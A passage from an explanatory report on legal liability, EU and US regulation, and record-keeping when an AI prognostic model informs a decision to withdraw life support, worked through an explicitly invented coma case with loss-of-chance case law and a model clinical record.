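The son has to prove two links between the mistake and his loss. The first is that a careful doctor with accurate information would have continued treatment. He could prove this from the written record if it showed that the doctor estimated a 15% chance of recovery before seeing the model's prediction, and that she would have considered a 10% chance enough to continue.

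The second link is much harder to prove. He may easily prove that she would have lived a few days longer on a ventilator, but that won't support a claim for years of lost life. To claim those years, he has to show what would have happened if treatment had continued, which nobody can now observe. In England, Texas and Ontario, he generally has to prove that she would more likely than not have recovered. If experts accept the corrected figure of 11%, he can't meet that standard.

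Courts have applied this rule to other lost chances. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a cancer diagnosis and cut the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected the claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. The Supreme Court of Texas refused to compensate a similar loss in *Kramer v. Lewisville Memorial Hospital* (1993), and Ontario's Court of Appeal did the same in *Cottrelle v. Gerrard* (2003).

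The consequences are perverse when a prognostic model is used. Suppose a hospital negligently withdrew life support from all 182 flagged patients, of whom 20 would have recovered. Each family could show only an 11% chance of recovery, so all 182 claims for a lost recovery could fail, even though the hospital had caused 20 avoidable deaths. The hospital could even use the model to argue that a patient with such a poor prognosis would have died anyway.

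Dutch courts can award damages for the lost chance itself. The Dutch Supreme Court confirmed this in *Deloitte v. Hassink* (2012), a case about tax advice. If each recovery was worth €500,000 (another invented figure), each family would get 20/182 of that, or about €55,000. The 182 families would get €10 million in total, the same as paying for 20 recoveries in full. Most of the money would go to families whose relative wouldn't have recovered, but the hospital would pay for the harm it caused.

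Evidence about the individual patient can change the result of a claim. If a patient's drug levels showed that lingering sedatives explained her coma, experts might put her chance of recovery at 60%. An English court could then treat it as proved that she would have recovered, and award full damages rather than 60% of them. Claims are therefore more likely to succeed after an obvious bedside error than after a hidden statistical fault that slightly lowers many patients' prospects.

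Criminal courts require even stronger proof. In *R v Broughton* (2020), the English Court of Appeal quashed the gross negligence manslaughter conviction of a man who had failed to get help for a woman who had taken drugs at a festival. An expert had put her chance of survival with prompt help at 90%, and the judges held that this left room for reasonable doubt. A prosecutor who had to prove that the invented woman would have recovered would have no realistic prospect of doing so with a figure of 11%.

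### European rules on high-risk AI

Unlike compensation, which comes after a death, the rules on AI and medical devices are meant to prevent mistakes. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions belongs to the highest risk class if those decisions could cause death. A commercial version of the invented model would almost certainly fall into that class and need an outside body to assess it. That requirement would also make it a high-risk system under the EU AI Act.

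The Act requires developers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of over-reliance, and ignore or override its output. The hospital, which the Act calls a deployer, has duties of its own:

- follow the developer's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
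- check that the data it enters are relevant and representative of the intended patients, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and tell the developer if it appears to be dangerous;
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months, if the hospital controls them.

A hospital that penalised doctors for rejecting predictions would probably breach the second duty, because its doctors would have formal authority to disagree but could not use it freely.

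These duties aren't yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need an outside assessment, which includes the invented model. Until then, a Dutch hospital still has to follow the Medical Device Regulation, data protection law and the ordinary standard of care.

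The AI Act requires that people be told when a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them, and it gives them a right to an explanation. Both provisions apply only to the separately listed uses, so they don't cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The son's claim to an explanation would therefore rest mainly on medical law and the hospital's own policy.

### The American rules on decision support

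American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration interprets the four conditions for the exemption. The software must:

1. not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory devices, or patterns such as an EEG;
2. work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or published guidelines;
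3. support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it;
4. let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

If the invented model analysed EEG recordings, it would fail the first condition and remain a device. If it used only age, examination findings and single blood tests, its status would be less certain. The FDA gives the example of software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help doctors and patients plan. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if it meets the other conditions. The FDA would still oversee software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care.

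The guidance treats time-critical decisions as failing the fourth condition because a doctor in a hurry can't properly review a recommendation. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a transcript of a public meeting in March, FDA officials applied this to software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours. However, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency didn't explain which decisions count as time-critical.

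A team deciding about withdrawal five days after a cardiac arrest can usually wait, so this decision may not qualify. That is a weakness in the approach, because having time to review a recommendation reduces over-reliance, but a mistaken withdrawal is still fatal.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends describing in plain language how developers built and tested the software, which patients' data they used and what information is missing for the patient at hand. "Poor outcome expected" alone would fall well short of this. A better display would show the 2 in 182 and how many deaths followed withdrawal, and warn that the model has no information on whether sedatives have cleared. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may use another method that lets doctors review the basis for the output.

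The exemption covers only software for health professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a device, so a preference predictor that advised the son directly might be regulated differently from one that advised his mother's doctors. The rules could change again if the predictor used a language model. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper creates no new requirements, but the agency plans formal guidance.

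### What professional bodies expect

Professional regulators generally hold the doctor responsible for using AI properly. Britain's General Medical Council tells doctors that they remain responsible for the decisions they make when using it. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, took a similar position in 2024. A doctor who follows either body's advice can't treat an algorithm's prediction as an instruction to withdraw life support.

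The American Medical Association's guidance on futility disputes, which Prince and colleagues summarise, starts with several steps to resolve the disagreement. If those fail, the case goes to an ethics committee, and then the team tries to transfer the patient. Treatment may stop only after that. Local law takes priority, so following this sequence wouldn't allow an Ontario doctor to bypass the Board or, under *Townsend*, an English hospital to bypass the court.

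### A model record for the invented case

Suppose the woman is in an English hospital that hides predictions until the responsible doctor has entered an estimate. On the fifth day she pulls her hand away from a painful stimulus. All names and details in this record are invented.

| Item | Entry | Status in England |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical findings | 112 hours after the heart restarted. Normal temperature throughout; sedatives stopped at 36 hours and cleared. High neuron-specific enolase. Pulls hand away from pain. | Required |
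| System and version | Coma outcome model, version 2.3, run at 96 hours. | Good practice |
| Output | "Poor outcome expected"; 1.1% chance of recovery. Poor outcome means death, lasting unconsciousness or severe disability. | Good practice |
| Stated uncertainty | In testing, 2 of 182 flagged patients recovered (interval 0.1% to 3.9%). Could be about 11% after allowing for deaths that followed withdrawal. | Good practice |
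| Independent estimate | 15%, entered by Dr Marsh before she saw the output. | Good practice |
| Patient's values and their source | Would accept several more weeks on a ventilator for a 10% chance of recovery. Source: her son, recalling a talk last year after a friend's stroke. No advance refusal or attorney found. | Required |
| Decision | Continue life support for five days, then review. Obeying a command counts as improvement, failure of further organs as decline. | Required |
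| Reasons | The model doesn't use the response to pain. Dr Marsh's estimate is above the chance the patient would accept. | Required in substance; explaining the difference from the model is good practice |
| Dissent | Dr Cole thinks the hand movement was a reflex and would propose withdrawal now. The son agrees with continuing. | Good practice for colleagues' views; required for the family's |
| Decision-maker | Dr Ruth Marsh, consultant in intensive care. | Required |

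"Required" here covers both legal and professional duties. Regulations from 2014 require English healthcare providers to keep an accurate and complete record of each patient's care, including decisions about treatment. The Mental Capacity Act requires doctors to consider her values and consult her son, and the record is the obvious way to prove that they did. The General Medical Council expects doctors to record their findings, the preferences people express, and who made each decision. No English rule specifically requires the record to include the software version or a separate human estimate. But if the team relied on the prediction, the recorded reasons would be incomplete without it.

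In Texas, the attending physician must sign the record of a decision made with a relative. An Ontario hospital should record who gave consent and why that person had priority to give it. Dutch hospitals will have to keep the system's logs once the postponed AI Act duties apply, but a log of what the software displayed doesn't include the doctor's reasons for agreeing with it.

The son needs to know whom to ask about the decision, and a court needs to know whose belief about the patient's best interests it is judging. Naming one decision-maker may still seem unfair when a whole team contributed. Christian Concern's *Hospital broke the law in withdrawing life-sustaining treatment* (2026) reports that an expert advised the trust in the *Townsend* case to record refusals of treatment as team decisions, so that no individual was responsible. This account is partisan, since Christian Concern is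 a campaign group that supported the family. Such advice can be reasonable because doctors in bitter disputes may face threats, but the hospital can keep a name out of public documents and still include it in the patient's record.

Dr Cole's disagreement doesn't need to go to court while treatment continues and the review is only days away. If the team proposes withdrawal at the review, Dr Marsh should make a new entry with a fresh examination and estimate, and note whether the model has been run again and whether the son agrees. If he doesn't, and discussion and mediation fail, the next entry should give the date the hospital applied to the Court of Protection.
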